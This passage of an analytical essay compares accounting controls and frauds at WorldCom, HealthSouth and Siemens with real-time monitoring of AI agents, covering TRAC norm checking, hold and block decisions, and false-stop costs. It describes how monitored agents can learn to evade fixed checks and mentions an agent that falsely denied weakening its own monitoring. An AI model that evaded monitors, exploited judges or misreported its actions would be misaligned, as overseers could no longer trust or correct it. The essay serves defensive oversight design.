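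The formula gives a fair estimate of the damage only if each action does a similar amount of harm and someone can undo it. If an agent puts wrong labels on files, 360 wrong labels take about six times as long to fix as 60. But if it emails a customer list to a stranger, the first email does nearly all the harm, so a detective control with even a five-second delay can only limit what follows.

Whether an action can be reversed also depends on time. A deleted file can be recovered until the company overwrites its last backup, and a wrong price is easy to correct until a customer pays it. A developer should therefore compare the monitoring delay with the time left to reverse each kind of action, rather than sort actions into fixed groups of reversible and irreversible.

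### Norms written in temporal logic

Stopping a violation in time requires a check that can follow a run as it happens. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, built one using linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. It starts with simple statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the agent pays" or "a manager approves", and adds operators such as "next", "until", "eventually" and "always". For example, "every invoice must eventually be paid" becomes

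□(*invoice* → ◇*paid*),

where □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually" and the arrow means "if … then".

At each step in a system called TRAC, a labeller, which can be a language model, marks which simple statements are true. An ordinary program then rewrites the norm as whatever the rest of the run still has to satisfy. Take the norm "no payment until approval", or (not *pay*) U *approve*, where U means "until". If the agent only reads the invoice, the norm doesn't change. If a manager approves, the norm becomes "true" and the program reports that the run satisfies it. If the agent pays first, the norm becomes "false" and the program reports a violation with the steps that led to it.

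State machines can check many of the same norms, but TRAC keeps each norm in readable form, so a developer can see what remains to be done and add or remove a norm during the run without rebuilding anything.

There is also a third verdict, "not violated or satisfied yet", and many written rules can never move from it to "violated" because they have no deadline. For example, no finite log can violate "every invoice must eventually be paid", because the payment might still come later. Such a rule needs a deadline to be enforceable. One norm in the study included one by allowing an agent to pick up a knife only if it cut something with it within the next four steps.

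### The audit of stored runs

Alamdari and colleagues first tested TRAC on finished runs from three simulated settings. In one, agents delivered 20 packages by truck under 27 norms, such as delivering package 3 before package 2. In another, they cooked a meal in a text game, and in the third, they used a thermometer in a simulated science laboratory. The researchers compared TRAC with language models that judged the log directly, ranging from Qwen 2.5, with 7 billion parameters, to Gemini 2.5 Pro. They measured performance by F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

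TRAC did best throughout. Even with a small model as its labeller, it matched or beat the largest models judging alone. Giving the judges a correct list of the facts at every step did not reliably help them, so their errors apparently came from reasoning about the order of events rather than from recognising them.

A further test used artificial logs to measure this weakness. The task was to determine whether one event occurred and another followed later. Smaller models began to fail when the events were about ten steps apart, and their accuracy fell almost to chance as the gap grew towards 1,000. The strongest models handled this pattern but declined in the same way on a more complex one with 16 possible sequences. Accuracy also fell as the number of norms rose from 1 to 20. This is a serious weakness in a judge monitoring an agent that gets an approval at step 12 and pays at step 400.

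The comparison somewhat favours TRAC, because the correct answers came from running TRAC with perfect labels. TRAC could lose points only through wrong labels, while a judge could also lose them by reading a norm differently. The named models are also well behind those of late 2026, which may handle longer gaps. Even if they do, there is still reason to use a program that tracks order, since it is cheaper to run and always gives the same verdict for the same labels.

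The labels are the weak point. The proof that TRAC's verdicts are correct assumes perfect labels, but accuracy was 98–99% in the laboratory, 87–99% in the kitchen and only 77–79% for the trucks. The largest model did little better on the trucks than the smallest (78% against 77%). As with other checks, the software's own records of tool calls are a safer source of labels, and using them would leave the language model to label only statements such as "the agent greeted the customer warmly".

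### Predicting the next three steps

TRAC can also run during a task and try to anticipate a violation. Before the agent acts, the system has the model generate several possible continuations, each three steps long, and checks them against the norms. If four out of ten contain a violation, the estimated risk is 40%. When the estimate reaches a set threshold, the system intervenes in one of three ways:

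- It generates five possible actions and picks the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- It adds the unmet part of the norm to the agent's instructions, with an order to double-check.
- It takes the next action from a second copy of the model, which has instructions to obey the norms and none to complete the task.

Alamdari and colleagues tested each method in 40 runs per setting. The agents had to deliver five packages, cook a meal from four or five ingredients, or mix paints into a target colour. They received the norms at every step but still broke some of them without intervention. For every model in every setting, at least one of the three methods reduced violations. The reductions varied a lot, and no single method was the right choice in every case, so a developer would have to test the methods on the agent in question.

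The agents' reward, such as for packages delivered, did not fall significantly, which is encouraging, but 40 runs would not reveal a small loss. If the outcome were success or failure and agents normally succeeded 80% of the time, a drop to 70% could easily look like chance. The researchers also chose models that would break the norms fairly often, and better-behaved agents have less to gain.

Prediction has two further limits. Ten continuations of three steps each require 30 extra model outputs for every real action. The continuations also contain no new replies from the outside world, and in the Medicare case the agent's behaviour depended on what the server sent back. A forecast made before a refusal could not have included the refusal, though one made just after might have shown the agent looking for another way in.

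### How much monitoring an agent needs

Few developers will want to predict every step of every run. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (September 2025), written partly by staff of OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities, gives three criteria for how much monitoring an agent needs. The third is affordances, which are what an agent's design enables it to do.

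| Criterion | More monitoring | Less monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Sensitive personal or financial data, health and safety, critical code | Scheduling, summaries, writing a CV |
| Reversibility | Payments, deletions, sent messages | Work in a test environment |
| Affordances | Free choice of tools, memory across sessions, long planning | Fixed tools and workflows, limited memory |

Partnership on AI recommends layers of monitoring before an action, during it and across several steps, because no single layer catches everything. It recommends that the monitors either halt the agent or refer the case to a person, and warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent.

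The criteria are sensible but give no guidance for when they conflict. Scheduling a meeting is low-stakes, yet it involves sending invitations, which are irreversible once sent. If irreversibility alone called for strict control, someone would have to approve every invitation. Payments also count as irreversible under these criteria, though accountants have long treated many of them as recoverable. The criteria are more useful when a developer applies them to individual actions, since one agent may send both a lunch invitation and a legal notice.

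### Five responses to an action

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) distinguish between auditing after the event, monitoring in real time and steering an agent while it works. Combining distinctions like these with the accountants' controls gives five grades of response.

| Response | In accounting | For an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Enter a routine payment in the ledger | Log the reading of a public web page |
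| Warn | Alert a manager to an unusual cost | Remind the agent of a norm it may be about to break |
| Hold | Delay a payment until three documents agree | Wait for approval before emailing 5,000 customers |
| Block | Refuse an invoice number already paid | Refuse to delete the last backup |
| Halt | Suspend a clerk's account | End the run and cancel its passwords after a break-in |

The choice between recording an action and holding it for approval depends mainly on how much harm a later response could undo. As with the cost rule for investigations, the developer multiplies the probability of a violation by a loss, which here is the extra harm from acting late. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of being a violation and holding it costs $15. If the action deletes a table that someone can restore for $200, holding it saves only $2 on average, so the developer should let it run and record it.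 If the action sends out confidential data and a leak would cost $200,000, holding it saves $2,000 on average, so the developer should hold it.

A warning is easy to issue, but it leaves the decision with the agent. *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* reports a test in which models received the relevant law and worked examples of the exact breaches to avoid. Average compliance rose only from 31% to 44%, and the best model reached 70%. A reminder at the moment of risk, as in TRAC, may work better than general instructions at the start, but neither is enough for an irreversible action.

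Blocking suits norms that a program can test with few errors. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* presents Agent-C, which checks an action while the model is still writing it. If the action would break a norm, Agent-C has the model write a permitted one instead. Its guarantee covers only norms written in its formal language. When a norm requires judgement, it is better to hold the action for approval, provided that the approver reads the request.

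A monitor should halt an agent when one of its actions casts doubt on everything it might do next. For example, an agent that has disabled its own logging should not be left running to try another approach. Agents that can choose their tools freely should also be halted earlier, because an agent with a command line can often get round a block on one command by using another.

The developer also has to decide what the agent may do when the monitor fails. The agent can still read a public page, but it should not take an irreversible action until the monitor is working again.

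### The cost of a false stop

A three-way match often stops legitimate payments. O'Reilly's *Automate Three-Way Matching* says that most companies do the matching manually, and that it is painfully slow and produces a "startling number of exceptions". A payment may be held because a delivery was one box short or a clerk typed the wrong order number. If a supplier offers 2% off for payment within ten days, wrongly holding a $7,200 invoice for two weeks costs the company $144. Companies therefore often accept small differences.

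For agents, the main drawback of stopping an action is usually the delay. If a monitor wrongly holds 1% of calls and a person takes 20 minutes to clear each one, a task with 500 calls will have five false holds on average, which add 100 minutes to 42 minutes of work. If the monitor wrongly holds only 0.1% of calls, the average delay is ten minutes.

Developers can easily underestimate how often a monitor will stop innocent runs. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models* describes CRC Monitor, which stops a model as soon as the safety score for its latest step falls below a threshold. It performed nearly as well as systems that analyse the whole history of scores. The threshold is hard to choose because a limited test set may contain unusually few false alarms by chance. A monitor that wrongly stops none of 300 innocent runs could still have a true false alarm rate of about 1%, so the developer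 should leave a margin when setting the threshold.

Stopping an agent partway through a task can also do damage. If an agent is moving money between two accounts and stops after the withdrawal, the money is in neither. Databases avoid this by grouping such steps so that either all or none take effect. Agents need a similar arrangement before a monitor can safely stop them at any moment.

Postponing an action's effect is often less disruptive than interrupting the agent. Outgoing emails can wait ten minutes in a queue, and deleted files can go to a folder that the agent can't empty. If the monitor and its reviewer respond within five minutes, a detective control works like a preventive one, and harmless tasks barely slow down. Postponing the effect doesn't work when the agent needs an immediate reply from outside, such as when it queries someone else's server.

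### When the monitor takes part in the process

The accountants' objection to blocking applies to agents too. A monitor that blocks or replaces actions helps determine the result, so whoever runs it is partly judging their own work. Kuenkaikaew and Vasarhelyi acknowledge that, on the traditional view, reviewing transactions before they go through is a control, not auditing.

The best reply is to accept that description and divide the work, as the IIA does: management monitors, and internal auditors test the monitoring. In an AI company, the team that operates the agent would have the power to block its actions, and a separate group would test the blocks without approving individual actions.

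Intervention also changes the evidence about how an agent behaves. Suppose an agent attempts 100 violations in a month and the monitor blocks 90. A developer who counts only completed violations sees ten and may conclude that the agent is well behaved. If someone then relaxes the monitor to save time, violations like the 90 it blocked can go through. The log therefore has to record each action the agent proposed, along with whatever the monitor replaced it with.

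Blocked actions are also harder to judge, because nobody sees what they would have done. Reviewers can run a random sample of them in a closed copy of the environment. If most are harmless, the norm or the threshold is too strict.

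## Frauds that passed the checks, and how monitored people adapt

A monitor can stop or reverse only the actions it flags, and some of the largest accounting frauds went on for years. The people who committed them knew which checks the auditors used, and some gave orders to the people who ran those checks.

### False entries from the top at WorldCom

In management override, someone uses senior authority to bypass or falsify controls. The telephone company WorldCom is the best-known case. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the company announced in late June 2002 that it had understated its expenses by $3.8 billion. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act a month later.

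WorldCom paid other telephone companies to carry calls over their lines, and its finance staff recorded part of these costs as assets, as if the company had bought equipment. If a company records a $1 billion bill as an expense, this year's profit falls by $1 billion. If it wrongly records the bill as an asset that lasts ten years, this year's profit falls by only $100 million and is overstated by $900 million. The debits equal the credits either way. WorldCom really owed the money, so a control on payments would have found nothing wrong. The fraud was in later entries that moved the cost from one account to another. The chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, was responsible for those entries and later pleaded guilty. In *S.E.C. v. WorldCom, Inc.*, Judge Rakoff (2003) wrote of criminals who use "the vehicle of a public company to commit a massive fraud".

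Smaller organisations have the same weakness. Nigrini's list of frauds by senior staff includes a vice president of finance at Koss Corporation who took $34 million, mostly from the bank, and a hospital's finance chief who invented a supplier. The list leaves out honest managers, so it can't show how common such frauds are, but it shows that the people who approve payments sometimes steal.

### Checks designed after the fraud

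In *Learning from WorldCom* (2006), Kuhn and Sutton worked backwards from the company's fraud methods to continuous checks that could have detected them. An obvious check would be to flag any large transfer from an expense account to an asset account without a purchase order to show that the company bought something. This would probably have caught entries like WorldCom's if someone outside the finance department had received the flagged transfers.

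Another obvious check, tracking line costs as a share of revenue and investigating any sudden change, would have worked badly. A committee of WorldCom's board later found that the company had kept reporting a share of about 42% when the true figure was often above 50%. The false entries held the ratio steady, so a continuity equation fitted to the reported figures would have shown nothing unusual. To notice the problem, auditors would have had to compare the reported costs with figures that the finance staff didn't write, such as invoices from other telephone companies.

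Choosing between these two checks is easy now because we know which fraud to look for, which nobody knew in 2001. A check built from one fraud will catch that fraud, but that is little evidence that it will catch the next one. Even if the designers had not seen the case beforehand, one success in one attempt would only support 95% confidence that the check catches at least 5% of similar frauds. The number of false alarms also matters, because companies often have good reasons to move costs to an asset account, for example when their own engineers build a network and their wages become part of its cost. A fairer test would freeze the checks, then run them on the ledgers of other companies, some honest and some not, whose histories the designers don't know.

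In *Defrauding the Public Interest*, Cullinan and Sutton also questioned whether the redesigned audits of the period were likely to detect fraud, given the limits of internal controls. Even a control that works perfectly on clerks may not stop an executive who can order an exception to it.

WorldCom's own internal auditors, led by Cynthia Cooper, found the entries by searching the accounting system. Sullivan asked them to postpone their audit, but they took the matter to the head of the board's audit committee. Their success depended on having access to the ledger and being able to bypass Sullivan.

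### Would it have prevented Enron?

*Would Continuous Auditing Have Prevented the Enron Mess?* (2002) is a guest editorial by Vasarhelyi, Kogan and Alles, all advocates of continuous auditing. In a later paper on lessons for China, Alles and colleagues worried that opponents of modern auditing would use the scandals as an excuse for delay. Their argument that signed alarms make executives accountable is good, but it applies only if an alarm goes off.

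Much of Enron's trouble was in partnerships it kept off its balance sheet. The accounting rules allowed this if, among other things, outside investors supplied at least 3% of a partnership's capital and stood to lose it. A program could compare the recorded outside investment with the 3% minimum every night. At a partnership called Chewco, the recorded figure met the minimum, but cash from another partnership Enron had set up secured much of the outside money. The secured money was not at risk, so Chewco failed the test. To catch this, the program would have needed both the ledger and the side agreement that pledged the cash, and a person would have had to realise that the agreement mattered.

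Slow reporting was only part of the problem. Enron's auditors at Arthur Andersen knew about many of the partnerships and had accepted their accounting, so a daily report to the same auditors might have changed little. Continuous auditing could perhaps have exposed some of Enron's losses earlier, but it would have needed a reader willing to challenge the company, and the case for prevention assumes that such a reader existed.

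### Under the auditors' limit at HealthSouth

HealthSouth ran about 1,800 rehabilitation and surgery centres. In March 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, accused it of inflating its earnings to match Wall Street analysts' forecasts. The SEC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* set out the company's actual and reported earnings, before deducting tax and minority owners' share of the profit.

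| Period | Actual | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | −$191 million | $230 million |
| 2000 | $194 million | $559 million |
| 2001 | $9 million | $434 million |
| First half of 2002 | $157 million | $340 million |

According to the complaint, senior accountants met each quarter to decide how to fill the gap. They mostly lowered the estimate of how much of each patient's bill insurers would refuse to pay. This raised reported revenue, and auditors had few documents to check the estimate against. The accountants then needed matching increases in assets, so they recorded fictitious equipment at many of the centres. They varied the amounts because equal additions would have looked odd, and kept each below the size that the outside auditors, Ernst & Young, would question. When the auditors did ask about one addition, the staff altered a real invoice from another centre to support it.

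The complaint doesn't give the size of the limit, but Michael Vines, who worked in the fixed assets department, gave a figure under oath at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in October 2003. He said his supervisor had asked for expenses between $500 and just under $5,000 to be moved into asset accounts, because the auditors did not look at items below $5,000.

The evidence has some weaknesses. Vines testified in an earlier case that the government had promised not to bring charges in return for testimony, and Johnson (2003), in *SEC v. HealthSouth Corp.*, wrote that the testimony raised serious questions about the witnesses' motives. The auditors may also have used a different limit for the fictitious equipment than for ordinary expenses. A jury acquitted the chief executive, Richard Scrushy, on all 36 criminal counts, according to CFO magazine. In a civil case, where the standard of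 proof is lower, Justice Woodall of the Alabama Supreme Court upheld a $2.876 billion judgment against him. The false entries are much less in doubt, since 15 people had pleaded guilty by the time of the House hearing.

The false amounts in one manager's accounts came to close to $80 million in some quarters, according to a second SEC complaint, against five members of the accounting staff. Moving that much in items of less than $5,000 takes more than 16,000 entries, or about nine for each centre. If the auditors had lowered their limit to $1,000, and the accountants had learned of it, the same fraud would have taken more than 80,000 entries. That would have meant more work and more chances of a mistake, but the lower limit alone would not have stopped the fraud.

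The totals were harder to disguise than the individual entries. By the middle of 2002, according to the second complaint, HealthSouth had overstated its property and equipment by about $1 billion, a third of the reported figure. At the hearing, Congressman Greg Walden asked how auditors could overlook so much. Vines answered that they looked at individual costs instead of the overall cost. Comparing each centre's recorded equipment with its orders, or with a count of what was in the building, would not have depended on the size of any entry. A graph of entries by amount might also have shown a suspicious number just below $5,000, and a random review with no lower limit would have included some of them.

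HealthSouth later blamed Ernst & Young for missing the fraud. An arbitration panel ruled against HealthSouth, and the Alabama Supreme Court let that ruling stand (Alabama Public Radio, 2014).

### A correct warning that led nowhere

Diana Henze, who ran the process that combined the centres' accounts at the end of each quarter at HealthSouth, did notice the fraud. In 1998 she saw earnings jump after the accountants asked her to reopen the books for more entries, sometimes for the third or fourth time. She told the hearing that the changes always raised earnings to the level Wall Street expected.

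In the autumn of 1999 Henze complained to the compliance department. She gave its director, Kelly Cullison, database queries for finding the suspect entries. Cullison ran them and found large amounts, but had no access to the documents that should have supported the entries. Her supervisor later told her that the matter was resolved and the case closed. The SEC alleged that HealthSouth went on overstating its revenue for almost three more years, through the third quarter of 2002.

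The queries found large entries of the kind that Henze suspected, but the people who could explain those entries controlled the evidence and had reason to want the complaint closed. Teresa Sanders, the chief internal auditor, was in no position to help because she reported to Scrushy and had no access to the corporate books. The finance chief had also switched off her computer access to the centres' ledgers. In more than nine years, she met the board's audit committee separately from the full board only once, and an executive vice president was in the room. Cooper at WorldCom had access to the books and a route to the board, which probably explains more of the difference between the two outcomes than the quality of the queries does.

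The same thing could happen with an alert about an agent. If the reviewer can see only the monitor's score and has to ask the agent's developers for the trajectory, the developers can end the investigation by saying they have looked into it.

### Bribes outside the record at Siemens

WorldCom and HealthSouth both left false entries in their ledgers. But bribery can leave a ledger in which every entry has an invoice and an approval, because the illegal part happens outside the ledger.

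Police in Munich searched Siemens offices in November 2006. In December 2008 Siemens pleaded guilty in the United States to breaking the accounting and control rules of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the American law against bribing foreign officials. It agreed to pay about $1.6 billion to American and German authorities. The SEC counted at least 4,283 bribes, worth about $1.4 billion, between 2001 and 2007. Some of the money went through consultants who passed it on to officials. Employees also collected cash from company "cash desks", and some managers signed approvals on removable notes, which left no signature once peeled off.

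The case came to light in the years when Siemens was testing and then extending automated monitoring. The pilot compared system settings in the United States with an approved baseline and wasn't built to find bribes, so the case doesn't mean that the monitoring failed. But it does show the limits of that kind of monitoring, because a manager can hire a consultant to bribe a minister while all the password rules and approval settings are correct.

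A monitor that read every payment might not have done much better. The average bribe, about $330,000, was far above most limits, but a consultant's invoice can match a signed contract and carry two approvals. A warehouse can count delivered goods, but not advice. An auditor could have asked to see what the highest-paid consultants had produced, but someone would still have had to judge whether a thin report was worth $330,000. To check the cash payments, the auditor would have needed receipts from the recipients, who had every reason not to write any.

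### How honest people adapt

Honest employees also change their behaviour under monitoring. A clinic manager who needs $12,000 of equipment by Friday may split the purchase into two $6,000 orders to avoid a second approval that takes a week. Nobody gains anything improperly, but the record looks like fraud. If the company's only response is to flag split orders, it will keep getting exceptions from people who are trying to do their jobs. A faster route for urgent approvals might prevent most of them.

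Sometimes the system gives people no truthful option. Steve Schlatter, a physical therapist who managed a HealthSouth clinic, told the House hearing about a Medicare billing code for treating two or more patients at the same time. HealthSouth's automated documentation system didn't offer clinicians that code, although Schlatter described group treatment as common in the company. A program that compared bills with the system's records could have found that they matched even though both were wrong. After nearly two months of asking the company for a written policy, Schlatter stopped treating patients together at the clinic.

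HealthSouth also had a 50-point checklist, called the Pristine Audit, for Ernst & Young to use at its centres. The points included whether a centre looked tidy and whether the music was at an acceptable level. Sanders, who drew up the list on Scrushy's orders, said it was cosmetic and had nothing to do with the financial books. A centre could get full marks even if its accounts included fictitious equipment.

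Controlled evidence on honest managers is scarce. Hunton, Mauldin and Wheeler ran an experiment on how continuous monitoring changes managers' decisions, apparently looking for both helpful and harmful effects (*Potential Functional and Dysfunctional Effects of Continuous Monitoring*, 2008). Its results can't be relied on because Bentley University later concluded that the lead author, James Hunton, had committed research misconduct. Another of his papers, on analysts' forecasts, was retracted after the university's report (*Retraction Statement*, 2015).

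This question is worth a new experiment. Researchers could randomly assign managers to daily or quarterly monitoring, give them all the same investment decisions, and record both the rules they break and the good projects they abandon. If researchers counted only broken rules, monitoring that frightened managers into breaking fewer rules would look like a success even if it also made them abandon good projects.

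### When a fixed check becomes a target

HealthSouth's accountants kept false entries under the auditors' limit because they knew the limit and it rarely changed. An agent that acts with intent can work around a known, fixed check in the same way. Training that rewards an agent for passing the check can also lead it to do this without any intent.

Suppose an agent commits 100 violations of one kind in a month and 20 of another. The monitor catches 80% of the first kind but only 10% of the second, so it flags 80 + 2 = 82 of the 120 violations. The developer then trains the agent to avoid whatever the monitor flags. Violations of the first kind fall to 10 a month, while the second kind stays at 20 because the training rarely penalised it. The monitor now flags 8 + 2 = 10 of the remaining 30.

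| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 120 | 30 |
| Flagged violations | 82 | 10 |
| Recall | 68% | 33% |

In this example, the training eliminated three-quarters of the violations. But a developer who looks only at the exceptions will believe it eliminated 88%, and the monitor now misses two out of three violations. This can happen even if the agent doesn't know that the monitor exists.

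Something similar happened in the 2026 PROBE study, where one version of the trained tester learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. That model was looking for violations rather than trying to avoid blame, but the cause was the same. Its training rewarded the judge's verdict, whether or not the verdict was correct.

A developer can get a similar result without training on the monitor. If it tests ten versions of an agent and releases the one with the fewest exceptions, it may be choosing the best-behaved version or the one whose violations the monitor is worst at recognising. The developer can't tell which from the number of exceptions.

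Auditors have long dealt with the problem of predictable checks. The international auditing standard on fraud, ISA 240, treats management override as a risk at every company and requires auditors to test journal entries and make some of their procedures unpredictable. For agents, a developer could use one set of checks in training and keep another solely for measurement, run by people who don't share its results with the training team. If exceptions fall sharply on the first set but barely move on the second, the agent has probably learned to pass the checks rather than follow the norms. Random review also helps because the agent can't predict what will be reviewed, but even secret checks need a protected log.

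Secrecy should be limited, however, because people and agents can only follow norms they have been told about. The developer should publish the norm and keep secret only some of the ways it tests for violations. At HealthSouth, the harm came from employees knowing that nobody would check entries below $5,000, not from their knowing that false entries were forbidden.

### Where the comparison with fraud fails

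Fraud investigators often look for pressure, opportunity and a way to justify the act, three conditions they call the fraud triangle. HealthSouth had all three. Its managers wanted to meet Wall Street's forecasts, and their authority over the books gave them the opportunity. Henze testified that the controller, Bill Owens, had justified the entries by saying that innocent people would lose their jobs if the company missed its numbers.

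With an agent, investigators can assess only opportunity in the usual way. An agent may break a norm without a motive, because it misread an instruction, received conflicting instructions, or kept trying to finish a task after it should have stopped. Looking for someone who benefits, or for unexplained wealth, will reveal nothing about the agent, though it still makes sense to ask who benefits when investigating the company that runs it.

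An agent without a motive may also have no reason to hide anything. HealthSouth's accountants hid their fraud by splitting entries, varying the amounts and altering an invoice. An agent that makes an honest mistake may describe it fully in its trajectory, where even a simple check can find it. A rule that a dishonest accountant would soon get round could therefore work well on agents for a long time. It would be wrong to rely on this, given the OpenAI agent that falsely denied weakening its monitoring. A badly written norm or an incomplete log may also explain a missed violation, so it isn't necessarily an attempt to evade the monitor.

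Accountants separate fraud from error by asking whether the person acted on purpose. A developer can rarely tell whether an agent did, and often doesn't need to. Restoring a deleted database takes the same work whether or not the agent meant to delete it, so the developer can leave intent to the investigation after the alert.

Large frauds also need accomplices, who can reveal them. After leaving HealthSouth, Vines posted messages on Yahoo about the company's accounts. The SEC admitted in court that it had modelled its complaint on the guilty plea of Weston Smith, a former finance chief. Copies of an agent have no career to protect and no prison sentence to negotiate, so a developer can't count on one of them to report the others.

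## Cost, upkeep and why few organisations adopted continuous auditing

Most companies never adopted continuous auditing, which would have surprised many accountants in the 2000s. *Putting Continuous Auditing Theory into Practice* (Alles, Kogan and Vasarhelyi, 2018) cites a 2006 survey by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). Half of the firms that replied used some continuous auditing technique, and most of the rest planned to do so soon.

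### What the surveys counted

*Continuous Auditing and Continuous Monitoring Technology Implementation* (Gonzalez, Sharma and Galletta, 2012) compares that survey with two later ones and adds a new survey of members of the Institute of Management Accountants (IMA).

| Survey | Fully operational | In place, fully or partly | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC, 2006 | 13% | 50% | 31% |
| KPMG, 2010 | 7% | 20% | 3% |
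| Grant Thornton, 2011 | Not separated | 33% | Not separated |
| IMA members, 2011 | 21% | 43% | 16% |

The firms surveyed different groups of clients, so the fall from 50% to 20% doesn't prove that any company gave up continuous auditing. But if companies had carried out their 2006 plans, about 80% would have had a system by 2010, and no later survey found a share close to that. The IMA figures are probably too high, because only 210 of the 9,013 people who received the questionnaire sent a usable reply, and people whose companies had a system had more reason to answer.

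Loose use of the word "continuous" also inflated the figures. CFO magazine reports that some people applied it to any audit work done more often than quarterly, and that some companies applied it to repeating a failed audit several times in the following year. The IIA's definition required the work to be "more continuous" but didn't specify how much more. In the IMA survey, 61% of the companies with a system ran it monthly or quarterly, and about 26% ran it at least daily. That suggests that roughly one respondent in nine had a complete or partial system that checked anything every day.

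Later evidence also points to limited use. Eulerich, Georgi and Schmidt, in *Continuous Auditing and Risk-Based Audit Planning*, state that organisations do not commonly use continuous auditing, citing a 2018 survey by the accounting firm EY. Hassan, Salleh and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical evaluation of continuous auditing system use*, reviewed the research and still found no wide use. The most recent figures come from the Internal Audit Foundation's *2025 North American Pulse of Internal Audit*, which includes a survey of heads of internal audit from early 2024. About 19% rated their department's use of continuous monitoring as high or advanced, 27% as medium and 30% as low, while 24% had none. These are self-ratings, and a department with a single script could have rated its use as low.

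In the same survey, 74% called continuous monitoring important for the future of the profession. The Chartered IIA's *The Future of the Internal Audit Profession* (2026), based on discussions among auditors in Britain and Ireland, predicts that continuous auditing will become standard practice. Accountants have predicted this for two decades, so the forecast deserves little weight without evidence that the obstacles have changed.

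### The cost of describing a system

Before a program can check a system, someone has to describe how the system works. Vasarhelyi called this the major challenge at AT&T. Much of the knowledge was in the software or its manuals, and the developers couldn't tell beforehand whether anyone was an expert on a given part of the system. Vasarhelyi concluded that continuous auditing probably cost more to set up than a traditional audit, though it examined the system more deeply.

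Whether a check repays that cost depends on how long it lasts. If it takes *F* hours to build and *M* hours a year to maintain, and saves *S* hours of manual work a year, it pays for itself after

*F* / (*S* − *M*) years.

Suppose a check takes 300 hours to build and 60 hours a year to maintain, and saves 160 hours of labour a year. It saves as much time as it took to build after three years. If a yearly software upgrade adds 100 hours of repairs, the upkeep equals the saving and the check never makes up its build time. It may still be worth having if it finds violations that a sample would miss.

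This arithmetic helps explain why American Electric Power, a US electricity company, used continuous auditing for its low-risk areas. Jay Hoffman, its director of internal audit, told CFO magazine that he had eight people and did not want to assign one of them to an accounts-payable audit that was designed years earlier and unlikely to find many new problems. A program could repeat that audit while the person studied a new risk, such as data privacy. A familiar, stable process also takes little work to describe and rarely needs new rules.

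Even so, AEP's programme achieved little in its first three years. The auditors didn't know which data to analyse first, and they struggled to explain what an automatic test should look for. Hoffman eventually won them over by automating Sarbanes-Oxley tests, which they disliked and had to repeat every year. One script now searches all the journal entries in seconds for people who performed two duties that the company keeps separate. By the time of the article, AEP had automated 25% of its internal Sarbanes-Oxley tests.

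AEP also used the results to decide which audits to skip. If a routine found little suspicious activity in a stable process, the auditors could leave that process out of the annual plan. Skipping audits frees the most time, and it makes sense if auditors still check each skipped area by hand every few years.

### Data without a home and reports without a reader

When Microsoft started its continuous auditing programme, its advisers at PwC warned that the auditors would have trouble getting data. John Digenan, the internal audit director, doubted this but found they were right. The auditors easily got permission to use the data, but records such as travel expenses were in several places and formats, and the auditors needed them in one database. Microsoft solved the problem by persuading one of its product developers to join internal audit, which few other companies could have done.

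Finding someone to act on the results was also difficult. Business units at Microsoft asked for reports and then did nothing with them. The auditors therefore stopped handing a routine to management unless it had a named owner and a rule for escalating unresolved problems.

In the IMA survey, internal audit owned the continuous auditing system at 77% of companies but ran it at only 58%. IT departments ran it at 19% and risk managers at 16%. Having one department own the system and another run it can work, but each may assume the other is keeping the rules up to date.

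### How good rules go bad

A check can go wrong even if nobody changes it or the system it reads. Vasarhelyi warned that a years-old system that has been tested and left unchanged can still develop a weakness when someone alters another system that feeds it.

Vasarhelyi's telephone-billing example illustrates this. One dataset takes 2.3 tapes on average, and the normal range is 1.8 to 2.8. Small independent companies need about 0.7 tapes per dataset and the large Bell companies about 2.7, so an average of 2.3 means that a fifth of the datasets come from the independents. If their share grows to half, the ratio falls to 1.7 and the check raises an alarm every day, although no tape is missing. Widening the range would stop the alarms, but the check might then fail to detect missing tapes.

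HCA, the hospital company, accepted that its checks would become outdated. After eight years it had about 50 checks and at least 120 ideas for new ones, and a committee met three or four times a year to choose among them. The auditors had dropped checks that didn't work, and changes to the company's systems had made others pointless. The auditors also adjusted the checks they kept. A check for tired nurses first flagged anyone who worked 30% more than full-time hours. It produced far too many exceptions, a common reason for abandoning a check, and the hospitals confirmed that such hours were not unusual. HCA raised the limit to 50%, and the results became more useful to managers. A nurse who works 45% more than full-time hours may still be unsafe, so someone should compare the overtime records with medical errors.

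### What TD Bank left unmonitored

TD Bank, the US business of Canada's Toronto-Dominion Bank, neglected this work for years. American law requires banks to look for and report signs of money laundering. In October 2024 the bank pleaded guilty to conspiracy charges that included failing to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering, and agreed to pay about $3 billion to the Justice Department, the Treasury and other regulators.

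According to the Justice Department, the bank did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024. The automatic system did not cover domestic electronic transfers between banks, most cheques and many other kinds of transaction. From at least 2014 until late 2022, the bank added no new monitoring scenarios and made no material changes to the old ones. Meanwhile, it introduced new services, such as the payment app Zelle, without making sure that the system covered them.

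The cause was partly that the bank's executives enforced what they called a "flat cost paradigm", under which budgets were not supposed to grow each year even though profits and risks did. Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank's accounts between 2019 and 2023.

That amount is less than 0.004% of the unmonitored total, and some of it may have passed through channels that the bank did monitor. Nobody knows how much other criminal money went through. Senior staff knew about the gaps, so the case is better evidence of what happens when a company won't pay for upkeep than of how quickly rules become outdated on their own.

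### Who wanted it

In a 2002 paper, Alles, Kogan and Vasarhelyi argued that continuous assurance would spread only if somebody wanted it enough to pay for it, and that technology was not the main obstacle. No law required companies to give investors an audit opinion more than once a year, and few investors were asking for a daily one.

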